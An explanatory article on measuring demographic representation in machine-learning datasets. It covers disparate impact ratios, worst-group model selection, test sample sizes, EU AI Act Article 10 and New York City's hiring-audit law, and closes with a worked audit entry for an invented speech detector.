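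Finally, a model can rely on a *shortcut*, an incidental association of the kind DataEval warns about. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more likely to classify patients without a drain as free of the disease. A diagnosis is most useful for these patients because nobody has treated them yet. If women with a collapsed lung had drains in fewer of their images than men did, the model would miss the disease more often in women, even if the data contained equal numbers of men and women.

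A model can use a person's sex as a shortcut. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment with a technique that images tissue using light and sound. The researchers built training sets in which an arterial disease was equally common in both sexes, twice as common in men, five times as common in men, or found only in men. A model trained on the last set can do well on its training data by treating being male as a sign of the disease. The headcount ratio for that set could look normal, but the label-rate ratio between women and men would be 0.

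### Balancing that fails or backfires

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) argues that balancing the data is not enough to remove gender bias in image recognition. In the face recognition results, a gap remained even with balanced data. Zhioua and colleagues found a case in which moving toward balance widened the gap.

In one study, researchers started with 100 men from a Dutch census and trained models with a growing number of women, from 2 up to 100. They chose the women at random, as a developer collecting more records would. As the number of women increased, the gap between the sexes grew by every measure except the AUC. The researchers attribute this to the added records coming from the same unequal society as the first ones. By their account, the models needed more than a few women to learn how strongly sex was associated with the outcome, and 100 were enough.

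When Zhioua and colleagues added only women with the positive outcome, the gap shrank. They recommend balancing outcomes rather than simply adding members of the smaller group. This needs care because the resulting data no longer match the real population. Balancing makes sense if the recorded outcomes are unfair, as they may be in hiring or lending, but it would make a medical model worse if it caused the model to predict disease in healthy women.

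*Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test, using data on 2,501 people who had applied for jobs at a service company. The company had let 60% of white applicants through to the next stage, compared with 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants, giving selection-rate ratios of 0.77 and 0.62 relative to white applicants. The researchers trained 9,702 models to predict these decisions from interview transcripts, personality questionnaires or both.

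Before training, they changed the data by *oversampling*, which means including some records more than once or adding artificial records that resemble them. By adding Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed, they could raise the ratios in the training data to 1, or even to 1.4, which favors the minority applicants. They then measured the ratios in the models' predictions for other applicants, whose records they had left alone. These are the results for the most accurate type of model when it selected half of the applicants:

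| Training data | Black/white ratio | Hispanic/white ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.72 | 0.61 | 70.6% |
| Equal selection rates | 0.75 | 0.65 | 69.3% |

Removing the whole disparity from the training data removed only a small part of it from the predictions, and both ratios stayed below four-fifths. The likely reason is that the applicants' answers still differed between groups in ways that went along with the company's decisions. Making the groups equal in size as well added only about 0.01 to the ratios. (Group size may have had little left to contribute, because the oversampling had already added many minority applicants.)

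The loss of accuracy was also small, and the best model that used only interview transcripts was as accurate after oversampling as before. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the company's past decisions. Hickman and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the models had become worse at choosing employees or had merely stopped reproducing some of the company's mistakes.

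### Errors, decisions and harm

A higher error rate does not always harm the group that has it. Suppose a hiring program misjudges 10% of women and 5% of men, but its only mistakes are accepting unqualified women and rejecting qualified men. Women have twice the error rate, but men have the stronger complaint. An overall error rate combines the two kinds of mistake, so an auditor has to count them separately. The harm also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone whose wake phrase "OK Aura" goes undetected can repeat it, but a patient with an undetected collapsed lung may die.

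The more serious weakness in the argument is that a group can suffer harm without any measured error, as when a model copies supervisors who underrate women. Imagine a company with records on 500 men and 500 women, of whom 300 in each group are good at their jobs. Supervisors have rated all 300 of the good men as good, but only 200 of the good women. A model learns to reproduce the ratings perfectly:

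| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 500 | 500 |
| Actually good at the job | 300 | 300 |
| Rated good by supervisors and by the model | 300 | 200 |
| Errors measured against the ratings | 0 | 0 |
| Good workers whom the model rejects | 0 | 100 |

The headcount ratio is 1 and the measured performance gap is zero, yet the model rejects a third of the good female candidates. It would still do so with 50,000 women in the data instead of 500, since the additional ratings would have the same bias. Rolf and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, choosing the mix of groups that gives the highest accuracy, will not serve a group that the people labeling the data systematically misrepresent.

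The label-rate ratio of 0.67 is a sign that the ratings may be biased. To find out whether they are, the company would need evidence that doesn't depend on the supervisors, such as sales figures or a second set of ratings by people who don't know the workers' sex.

Unequal decisions are different from unequal errors. A program can select fewer women because it makes more mistakes about them, because it accurately reproduces biased labels, or because the women who applied were less qualified. More data about women could be expected to fix only the first of these causes.

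### A defense of the ratio as an early check

There is still a practical case for the ratio. Counting records takes minutes, and a developer can do it while there is still time to recruit more volunteers. By the time a developer finds a performance gap, another round of recordings may be too expensive. The count also covers groups that a performance test misses, such as the teenagers and people over 50 in the OK Aura data.

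The experiments support this defense best for groups that are absent or nearly absent from the data. Rolf and colleagues found that average error over the whole population rose sharply when animals supplied less than 10% of the photographs, or when patients aged 55 and over supplied less than 20% of the skin images, but changed little over the middle of the range. Larrazabal and colleagues found harm when a group supplied a quarter of the data. No result in this research shows accuracy beginning to fall at a ratio of 0.8, and a developer who spends money to raise a ratio from 0.7 to 0.9 may see no benefit.

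Collecting more data every time a ratio is low can do harm. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can burden a group with extra surveillance or bypass people's consent. More data can also make a model worse. They found that removing one source of skin images, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 images and contained no cancers, raised the AUC on the remaining sources from 0.890 to 0.905. But Alloula and colleagues worry that companies will use findings like theirs as an excuse not to invest in data from marginalized groups.

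A developer can often answer this question with the data she already has, by training the model several times with half of the women's clips removed and measuring the error for women on a large enough set of test speakers. If the error rises clearly, the model is still learning from additional women's voices, and recording more of them is likely to help. If it hardly changes, a shortage of women's clips is probably not the cause of any gap in accuracy, and she should check the labels, recordings and features first.

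## Why validation and test data need a separate count

A shortage of records from one group causes a different problem in each part of a dataset. In the training data, it limits what the model can learn about the group. In the validation data, it can lead the developer to choose a model that performs poorly for the group. In the test data, it can hide that poor performance. An auditor therefore needs a separate count for each part.

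### How validation data affect the choice of model

Suppose 90% of the validation records come from group A and 10% from group B, and a developer has to choose between two models:

| | Error for A | Error for B | Average over all records | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 12% |
| Model Y | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

Model X has the lower average error over all records (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%), although it is wrong about a fifth of group B. If the developer instead gives the two groups' error rates equal weight, model Y has the lower average, at 8% compared with 12% for model X. This requires group labels but no extra records. Model Y becomes the better choice once group B's weight in the average exceeds one sixth.

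Neither weighting is always right. If 10% of the users belong to B, then for every 1,000 users model Y makes 18 more mistakes about A and 10 fewer about B. A developer who chooses Y accepts eight more mistakes in total to reduce the number made about B, which would otherwise have far more than its share. But if 30% of the users belong to B, model X is worse even by total mistakes, with an average error of 8.8% against 7.2%. The validation data favored X only because they contained too few people from B.

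Choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups can leave every group with a less accurate model. *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (Forde, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) discusses three invented models for detecting skin cancer. The first is right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% of women and 92% of men, and the third for 86% of both. The third has no gap, but it is the least accurate for both sexes. A developer who wants the best result for the worse-served sex would pick the second.

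Forde and colleagues also trained a chest X-ray model 50 times, changing only the order of the images. For any one condition, the overall AUC varied by at most 0.023 across versions, but the gap between men and women in the true positive rate varied by as much as 0.23. All 50 versions learned from the same images, so no ratio calculated from the training data could have distinguished them. Some of the variation is probably noise, because the researchers included any condition with more than 50 test examples for each sex.

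### Selecting by worst-group accuracy

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group for which it is least accurate. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested how much it matters whether developers choose a model by this figure or by its overall average accuracy. The tests covered four standard datasets and seven training methods, with 50 combinations of settings for each.

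In this research, a group is usually a combination of a label and another characteristic. One dataset has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair. The headcount ratio of men to women is 0.72, the same as the ratio of women to men in the OK Aura data. But only 1,387 photographs show blond men. About 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so the label-rate ratio is 0.08. A headcount by sex would not show that a model could use a man's face as a shortcut for "not blond".

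These are the results for four of the methods, averaged over the four datasets:

| Training method | Uses groups in training | Worst-group accuracy, model chosen by worst group | Worst-group accuracy, model chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Balancing the labels | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Discarding records until groups are equal | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
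| Concentrating on the group with the highest error | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Across all seven methods, choosing the model by average accuracy lowered accuracy for the worst group by 10.4 to 24.4 percentage points. Ordinary training with the model chosen by worst-group accuracy did better than any of the special methods with the model chosen by average accuracy. A developer who can record group membership for only some of the data should therefore start with the validation set, which also takes less work to label. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), which found the same pattern, the validation sets were between a tenth and a half of the size of the training sets. *ProME* (2026), a recent method that needs no group labels for training, still uses them to choose the model.

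*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that developers can sometimes manage without group labels. It compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that choosing a model by its accuracy on the label it predicts worst worked surprisingly well. This makes sense for the celebrity photographs, where the neglected group, blond men, all have the less common label. It should help less when a model is slightly worse for women on every label.

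The other result comes from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). On a dataset of bird pictures, its method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% without group labels and 90.9% with them. The paper limits this finding to validation data that resemble the test data. If the validation set already has a fair number of records from the rare groups, the average reflects how well the model performs on them.

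Worst-group selection has its own drawbacks. If one group's recordings are so noisy that every model does worst on them, the developer will choose a model based on that group alone and ignore large differences between models for everyone else. Yang and colleagues also found that improving worst-group accuracy can reduce precision, which means more false alarms.

### When the validation set has too few records from a group

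Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used much smaller validation sets, of 200 images. In one experiment, a model had to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, which differed in color. In the training and validation data, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The model got 99% of the validation images right. On a test set with equal numbers of every combination of hospital and diagnosis, it got only 55% right, little better than chance, because it had mostly learned to tell the hospitals apart.

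Judging by the published scores, the model made two mistakes on the validation images, and these were the only two images from their group. Worst-group accuracy was therefore 0%, which should have been a warning. But a group of two can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so its accuracy is nearly useless for comparing models. Delzer and Bender found that some correction methods did better with faulty group labels than with correct ones, which they attribute mainly to the tiny groups in the validation data.

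The problem grows quickly as the number of records falls. Model Y makes half as many mistakes about group B as model X does. If their mistakes are independent and the validation set has 200 records from B, Y will almost always score better for that group. With 20 records, X will do at least as well as Y about a quarter of the time, and with two records, about 70% of the time (mostly because of ties).

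Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *ShakyPrepend*, found the same weakness in simulations. Adjusting a method's settings to reduce the worst group's error worked with 26,000 training points but was unreliable with 260. In the smaller sample, one method had a larger worst-group error than it would have had if its settings had been chosen using the overall error. They advise using the overall error when data are scarce. That avoids the noise, but in the example above it also leads back to choosing model X. Collecting more validation records from B is better where possible.

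Researchers have also looked for steadier criteria:

- *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) averages the accuracy of the three worst groups, which gave fairer results than the single worst group on most of its datasets when there were many groups.
- *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) ignores a fall in the worst group's estimated accuracy if it is within the range of sampling error. For a group of 100 records and an accuracy of 80%, that range is about 8 points.
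- Giving every group equal weight, as in the last column of the first table, uses all the records. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that models with a higher equal-weight accuracy also tend to have a higher worst-group accuracy.

The last of these is only a tendency. In one of Delzer and Bender's experiments, equal-weight accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.1% while worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%.

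### How many test cases a group needs

Once the developer has chosen a model, the test data have to show how well it works for each group. If a model's true accuracy for a group is *p* and the test set has *n* independent cases from that group, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a true accuracy of 95%, the margins are:

| Cases from the group | Margin in percentage points |
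|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6 |
| 70 | 5.1 |
| 300 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |

With 70 cases, a model that is right 95% of the time could easily score 90% or 100%. The formula also gives margins that are too narrow for small groups, as *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found for intervals of this kind. If a model gets all 70 cases right, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true error rate could still be 4%. *meval* (2025), a software package for comparing groups, switches to a different method for some measures when a group has 50 cases or fewer.

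Only the cases relevant to a metric count toward its sample size. If 5% of patients have a disease, a test set with 1,000 women contains about 50 who have it, and only those 50 can be used to measure how often the model misses it. With so few cases, a detection rate of 95% has a margin of error of 6 percentage points.

Detecting a gap between two groups takes more cases than measuring one group, because both figures are uncertain. In the formula from Singh and colleagues, with equal numbers from each group, the number of cases needed per group is

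(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. If the model is right for 95% of group A, the auditor needs:

| Accuracy for B | Gap in points | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10 | 140 |
| 90% | 5 | 430 |
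| 93% | 2 | 2,200 |
| 94% | 1 | 8,200 |

With only 70 cases per group, the auditor would detect the five-point gap about one time in five. An auditor who tolerates a small gap needs even more data, because the formula then divides by the square of the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance. Showing that a five-point gap exceeds a tolerance of two points takes about 1,200 cases per group.

### Proportional test sets and sampling by group

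A test set can match the population and still have too few cases from a minority. If group B is 10% of the population, a proportional test set of 1,000 has 100 cases from B. The inclusion ratio is 1, but model X is wrong about 20% of B, so the margin of error for that group is nearly 8 points. To detect the gap between 95% and 90%, a proportional test set needs about 3,000 cases in total, versus about 860 if the groups are equal in size.

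The usual solution is *stratified sampling*, in which the auditor decides in advance how many cases to draw at random from each group. Singh and colleagues show that equal numbers are not always the most efficient. The auditor should draw more cases from the group whose results vary more, which for accuracy is the group with an error rate closer to 50%. In the example with accuracies of 95% and 90%, 58% of the cases should ideally come from group B, but this saves only about 20 cases compared with equal numbers. The calculation requires a rough estimate of each group's accuracy, perhaps from a small pilot study.

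A test set with 500 cases from each group no longer resembles the population, so its unweighted average error is misleading. For model X, that average would be 12%. The auditor can correct this by weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of the population, which gives 5.6% again. Compared with a proportional test set of 1,000, the margin for overall error grows only from 1.4 to 1.6 points, while the margin for B shrinks from 7.8 to 3.5 points.

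### One ratio for two splits

López and colleagues calculated each OK Aura ratio from the training and validation data together, and their test set has no speakers aged 20 or under at all. A pooled ratio can conceal that a group is missing from one of the parts, as in this invented dataset:

| | Women | Men | Headcount ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| Validation data | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
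| Both together | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.67 |

The training data are balanced, but the validation data contain no women's voices, so the developer is choosing between models without any evidence of how well they work for women. Someone who saw only the pooled ratio of 0.67 could conclude that the training data have a moderate shortage of women's voices. Recording more women for the training data would raise the pooled ratio without solving the problem.

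A random split of thousands of clips can easily leave a small group out of the validation data, but it would hardly ever leave out a large one. Developers of speech models should put all of a speaker's clips in the same part of the split, since otherwise they would be evaluating the model on voices it was trained on. If a group has five speakers, and each has a 20% chance of going into the validation data, the chance that none of them does is about one in three.

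Splitting each group separately prevents this, because the developer can then assign one of the five speakers to the validation data on purpose. But one speaker is not enough to choose a model by. A ratio for each part would not reveal this shortage either, so the auditor should list the number of speakers from each group in each part, and how many of their clips have each label.

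## Representation in data law, standards and audit practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make representation in data a legal requirement for developers of *high-risk* systems, such as programs that screen job applicants and AI components of medical devices. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, the training, validation and test data for such a system must be "sufficiently representative" in view of its intended purpose. A wake-up word detector like OK Aura's would probably not count as high-risk.

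These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and in August 2027 for the regulated products in Annex I. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed both dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I.

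### What Article 10 compares the data with

The data are compared with the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used, and with the intended setting. For a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal, the relevant people are the applicants for those jobs, not the recruiters who operate the program or the population of the EU. The inclusion ratio, with the applicants as the reference population, suits this comparison better than the headcount ratio.

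Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not require the group proportions in a dataset to match those in the population exactly. A test set with equal numbers from a large group and a small one could reasonably count as sufficiently representative, because it lets developers measure performance on the small group more precisely. Developers must also assess how much data they need, which a disparate impact ratio does not measure.

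The setting can be "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional", so a demographic count covers only part of the requirement. DataEval points out that 100,000 images from one afternoon in one place may cover the conditions of use far worse than 5,000 collected deliberately across different conditions. *Recital 67*, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the same standard to labels. Equal numbers of men and women would therefore not be enough if the labels came from supervisors who had systematically underrated the women.

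One sentence in Article 10 may weaken the requirement by letting developers meet these standards with either individual datasets or a combination of them. This makes sense for a company that merges two regional collections into one training set. But a developer might also read it as permission to pool the training and validation data, and a pooled count can hide a validation set with no women in it. The text does not make clear whether such pooling is allowed.

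### No numerical threshold

Article 10 contains no minimum ratio, share or headcount. The EU deliberately wrote the high-risk requirements in abstract terms and left the detail to technical standards, as Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) explain in *European AI Standards*. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has published it in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a system meeting the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers, unless someone proves otherwise.

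Two draft standards, prEN 18284 on dataset quality and prEN 18283 on bias, deal with representation. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed both as under development in July 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, lists a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, the dataset standard will provide metrics and a method for assessing representativeness. Neither draft's summary mentions a minimum value.

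The final standards could still include a numerical threshold for representation, though a single number for every system seems unlikely. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, wanted the standards to give criteria for defining and measuring representativeness in specific systems. It accepted that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and the same difficulty applies to representation. The measures themselves have also been hard to agree on. When Davenport (2025), who leads the working group, outlined the bias standard in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, the section on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed".

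The ISO/IEC 5259 series provides international standards on data quality for machine learning. iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* describes a European technical report that adapts measures from part 2 of the series. These documents cover how to measure data quality and do not appear to set a general minimum ratio. An auditor who uses 0.8 in an AI Act assessment has taken the number from US employment guidelines.

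### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City regulates the results of hiring software instead of the data behind it. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, under which an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

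impact ratio = a category's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected category.

This is the same calculation as in the federal guidelines. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses each category's *scoring rate*, which is the share of its members who score above the sample median. If an employer is selective and its real cut-off is well above the median, this method can give a higher ratio than the real cut-off would, because the ratio tends to fall as the cut-off rises.

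The city's law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement, although it may have given a rejected applicant useful evidence for a lawsuit.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In a 2024 study, researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers without a report may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticized New York City's enforcement of the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least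 17 potential cases.

### Demographic benchmarking

The published audits also list how many candidates each group had, so outsiders can study the make-up of the applicant pool. Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025), of the audit firm Eticas, did this in *Demographic Benchmarking*. They took three audits, from the payroll company ADP, the law firm Sheppard Mullin and the recruiting platform RippleMatch, and compared the candidates with the 2020 census. Adding their figures for men and women gives these shares, in percent:

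| | US census | New York City census | ADP | Sheppard Mullin | RippleMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7 | 16 | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| Black | 13 | 20 | 24 | 9 | 10 |
| Hispanic | 20 | 27 | 17 | 12 | 7 |
| White | 55 | 32 | 42 | 56 | 15 |

Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose three measures, where *P* is a group's expected share, *R* is its actual share and *n* is the number of groups:

- *Demographic disparity* is *P* − *R* for one group.
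- *Total demographic disparity* is Σ|*P* − *R*|, the sum of the differences for all groups, ignoring their signs.
- *Normalized demographic disparity* is (1/*n*) Σ(|*P* − *R*|/*P*), the average difference relative to each group's expected share.

The total disparity from the US census, across the paper's 16 combinations of race and sex, is about 27 percentage points for Sheppard Mullin, 33 for ADP and 115 for RippleMatch, out of a possible 200.

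The normalized version gives small groups much more weight. Hispanic women are 10.45% of the US benchmark and 1.81% of RippleMatch's candidates, 83% below their expected share. Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander women are 0.11% of the benchmark and 0.04% of the candidates, 64% below their expected share. This second group adds about three quarters as much to the index as Hispanic women do, although its gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point and theirs is nearly nine points. This weighting is useful for spotting neglected minorities, but in a small dataset a handful of people could change the result.

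The benchmark is the weak part of the method. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they restricted the census figures to the active workforce, but they counted everyone aged 16 and over, including retired people. Their New York total is about 7.3 million of the city's 8.8 million people. They used national figures for the comparison because the law does not require audit data to come from New York candidates. Black candidates' share of the ADP pool is 1.9 times the national benchmark but only 1.2 times the city's. RippleMatch recruits students and recent graduates, so the whole adult population is a poor guide to who would apply through it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues acknowledge that job types and each platform's visibility may explain some of the differences.

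The RippleMatch figures also show how little an impact ratio reveals about representation. Dividing a group's share of selected candidates by its share of all candidates gives its selection rate relative to the average. This is 1.01 (1.82/1.81) for Hispanic women and 1.04 (36.16/34.84) for Asian men, the large group with the highest selection rate. The impact ratio for Hispanic women is therefore 0.97, close to parity, although they made up only 1.81% of all candidates. Neither the impact ratio nor the share of candidates describes the tool's training data, which the companies have not disclosed.

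Hispanic women might not appear among RippleMatch's impact ratios, because auditors are allowed to leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticize this exemption for its effect on Native American and Pacific Islander candidates, who make up about 0.2% and 0.04% of their New York benchmark. An auditor could leave out both groups even if the applicant pool matched that benchmark exactly. The RippleMatch data show that the exemption can also cover a group that makes up a tenth of the national population, if few of its members apply.

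### Datasets from the web

Applicants often state their race and sex on a form, but web pages and images rarely come with this information about the people who wrote them or appear in them. *SoUnD Framework*, by Díaz, Dev and colleagues, sets out a way to audit collections of web text and images for who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. The paper applies the framework to C4, a text collection of 356 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and LAION-400M, which has 400 million images with captions.

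For the first of these, auditors have to rely on indirect signs, such as pronouns and names of social groups in text, skin tone in images, and pitch in speech. These signs measure different things. A count of the word "women" measures how often writers mention women, not how many of the writers are women, and a model could learn a lot about women from text written almost entirely by men. Word lists also need to be adapted to each culture, and Díaz and colleagues note that the available tools work best for English and Western data.

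A group's associations in a dataset can matter more than its size. A collection might have equal numbers of images of men and women, giving a ratio of 1, but a much higher share of sexual images among those of women. An auditor could detect this by treating "sexual content" as the label and calculating a label-rate ratio.

Díaz and colleagues recommend recording whether each analysis uses the data directly or uses another program's estimate, such as a predicted age. That program may have its own biases, which then affect the audit. Few of their image analyses use the images directly.

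### Missing and guessed group labels

Missing labels distort a ratio when one group is less willing than another to answer. Suppose a speech dataset has 400 women and 600 men, a ratio of 0.67. If half of the women and 80% of the men state their sex, the auditor counts 200 women and 480 men, a ratio of 0.42. In general,

observed ratio = true ratio × (women's response rate / men's response rate).

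The auditor usually doesn't know the response rates but can still calculate limits on the ratio. In this example, 320 speakers have no recorded sex, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.25, if they were all men, to 1.08, if they were all women. Such a wide range is a good reason not to publish 0.42 on its own.

Guessing the missing labels replaces this uncertainty with errors, which can make a dataset look more balanced than it is. Suppose a collection has 900 images of people from group A and 100 from group B, and a program guesses the group correctly 90% of the time for both. It labels 90 of the B images correctly but also labels 90 A images as B. The auditor counts 180 images in B and 820 in A, so the headcount ratio of B to A rises from 0.11 to 0.22.

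An auditor who knows the program's error rates can correct for this. If *q* is B's share according to the program, *s* is the share of B that it identifies correctly and *t* is the same figure for A, then B's true share is

(*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

In this example, the corrected share is (0.18 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 10%. The correction works only if *s* and *t* were measured on similar images of people whose group is known. A program that is less accurate for one group can also make a balanced dataset look imbalanced. With 500 women and 500 men, a program that mistakes 30% of the women for men and 5% of the men for women would give a women-to-men ratio of 0.60.

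Wrong group labels can also make a performance gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of group B and 5% of group A, and a separate program assigns the group labels. If half of the people it labels as B really belong to A, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the measured error for B falls to 12.5%, while the measured error for A hardly changes. The measured gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 7.

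### The privacy objection

Asking people which groups they belong to is the obvious remedy, but it creates a record that somebody could leak or use to discriminate against them. People with the most reason to fear this may also be the least likely to answer. Guessing doesn't avoid the risk of leaks or discrimination, since a guess about someone's ethnicity can be sensitive information too.

EU data protection law gives special protection to some kinds of personal data, including data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An auditor can therefore count women in a speech dataset under the ordinary rules for personal data. For ethnicity, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out an exception that the 2026 amendment moved from Article 10 and broadened. A developer may use such data to detect and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and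 other data, including artificial or anonymized data, would not suffice. The developer must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

The exception used to cover only developers of high-risk systems, but it now extends to all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission had also proposed loosening the "strictly necessary" test, but lawmakers kept it. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended this in January.

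These safeguards make some audits harder. The ban on access by other parties could prevent an outside auditor from checking the developer's count, and once the data are deleted, nobody can recalculate it. Developers can reduce the second problem by keeping each group's total, although a total of one or two may identify the people counted. It is also unclear when the exception applies. Davenport's group left the exception out of the draft standards, partly because its members did not know how to standardize "strictly necessary".

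### An audit entry

The following entry is for an invented product, a detector that calls a nurse when a care home resident says "call a nurse". The company runs several homes and wants to use the detector in all of them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | Women and men, as speakers described themselves on a form |
| Unit counted | Speakers, each of whom appears in only one part of the data |
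| Ratios | Headcount and inclusion ratios, women to men |
| Reference population | All 12,000 residents on January 1, 2026: 8,400 women and 3,600 men |
| Left out of the ratios | 20 speakers who did not give their sex |
| Groups with no speakers | Residents under 65, of whom there are 300 |
| Labels | Half of each group's clips contain the phrase, in every part |
| Recording conditions | Quiet rooms only |

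The counts and ratios for each part are:

| | Women | Men | Sex not given | Headcount ratio | Inclusion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 240 | 160 | 12 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Validation | 60 | 40 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Test | 200 | 200 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Each test speaker recorded one clip with the phrase and one without, which gave these results:

| | Women | Men | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
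|---|---|---|---|
| Missed phrases | 24 of 200 (12%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 7.0 (1.6 to 12.4) |
| False alarms | 4 of 200 (2%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | −0.5 (−3.4 to 2.4) |

Women outnumber men in the training data but are still under-represented, because the homes have 2.33 women for every man. Even if all 12 speakers who did not give their sex were women, the inclusion ratio would be below 0.7. The test set has an even lower inclusion ratio because the company chose equal numbers of women and men to measure both groups well. Weighting the results by the residents' sex gives an overall miss rate of 9.9%, compared with 8.5% unweighted.

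The detector misses women more often, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The entry does not establish that a shortage of women's voices is the cause. The company could test this by retraining the detector with fewer women's voices. It also needs test recordings from residents under 65 and from rooms with a television on, because the present results cover neither.
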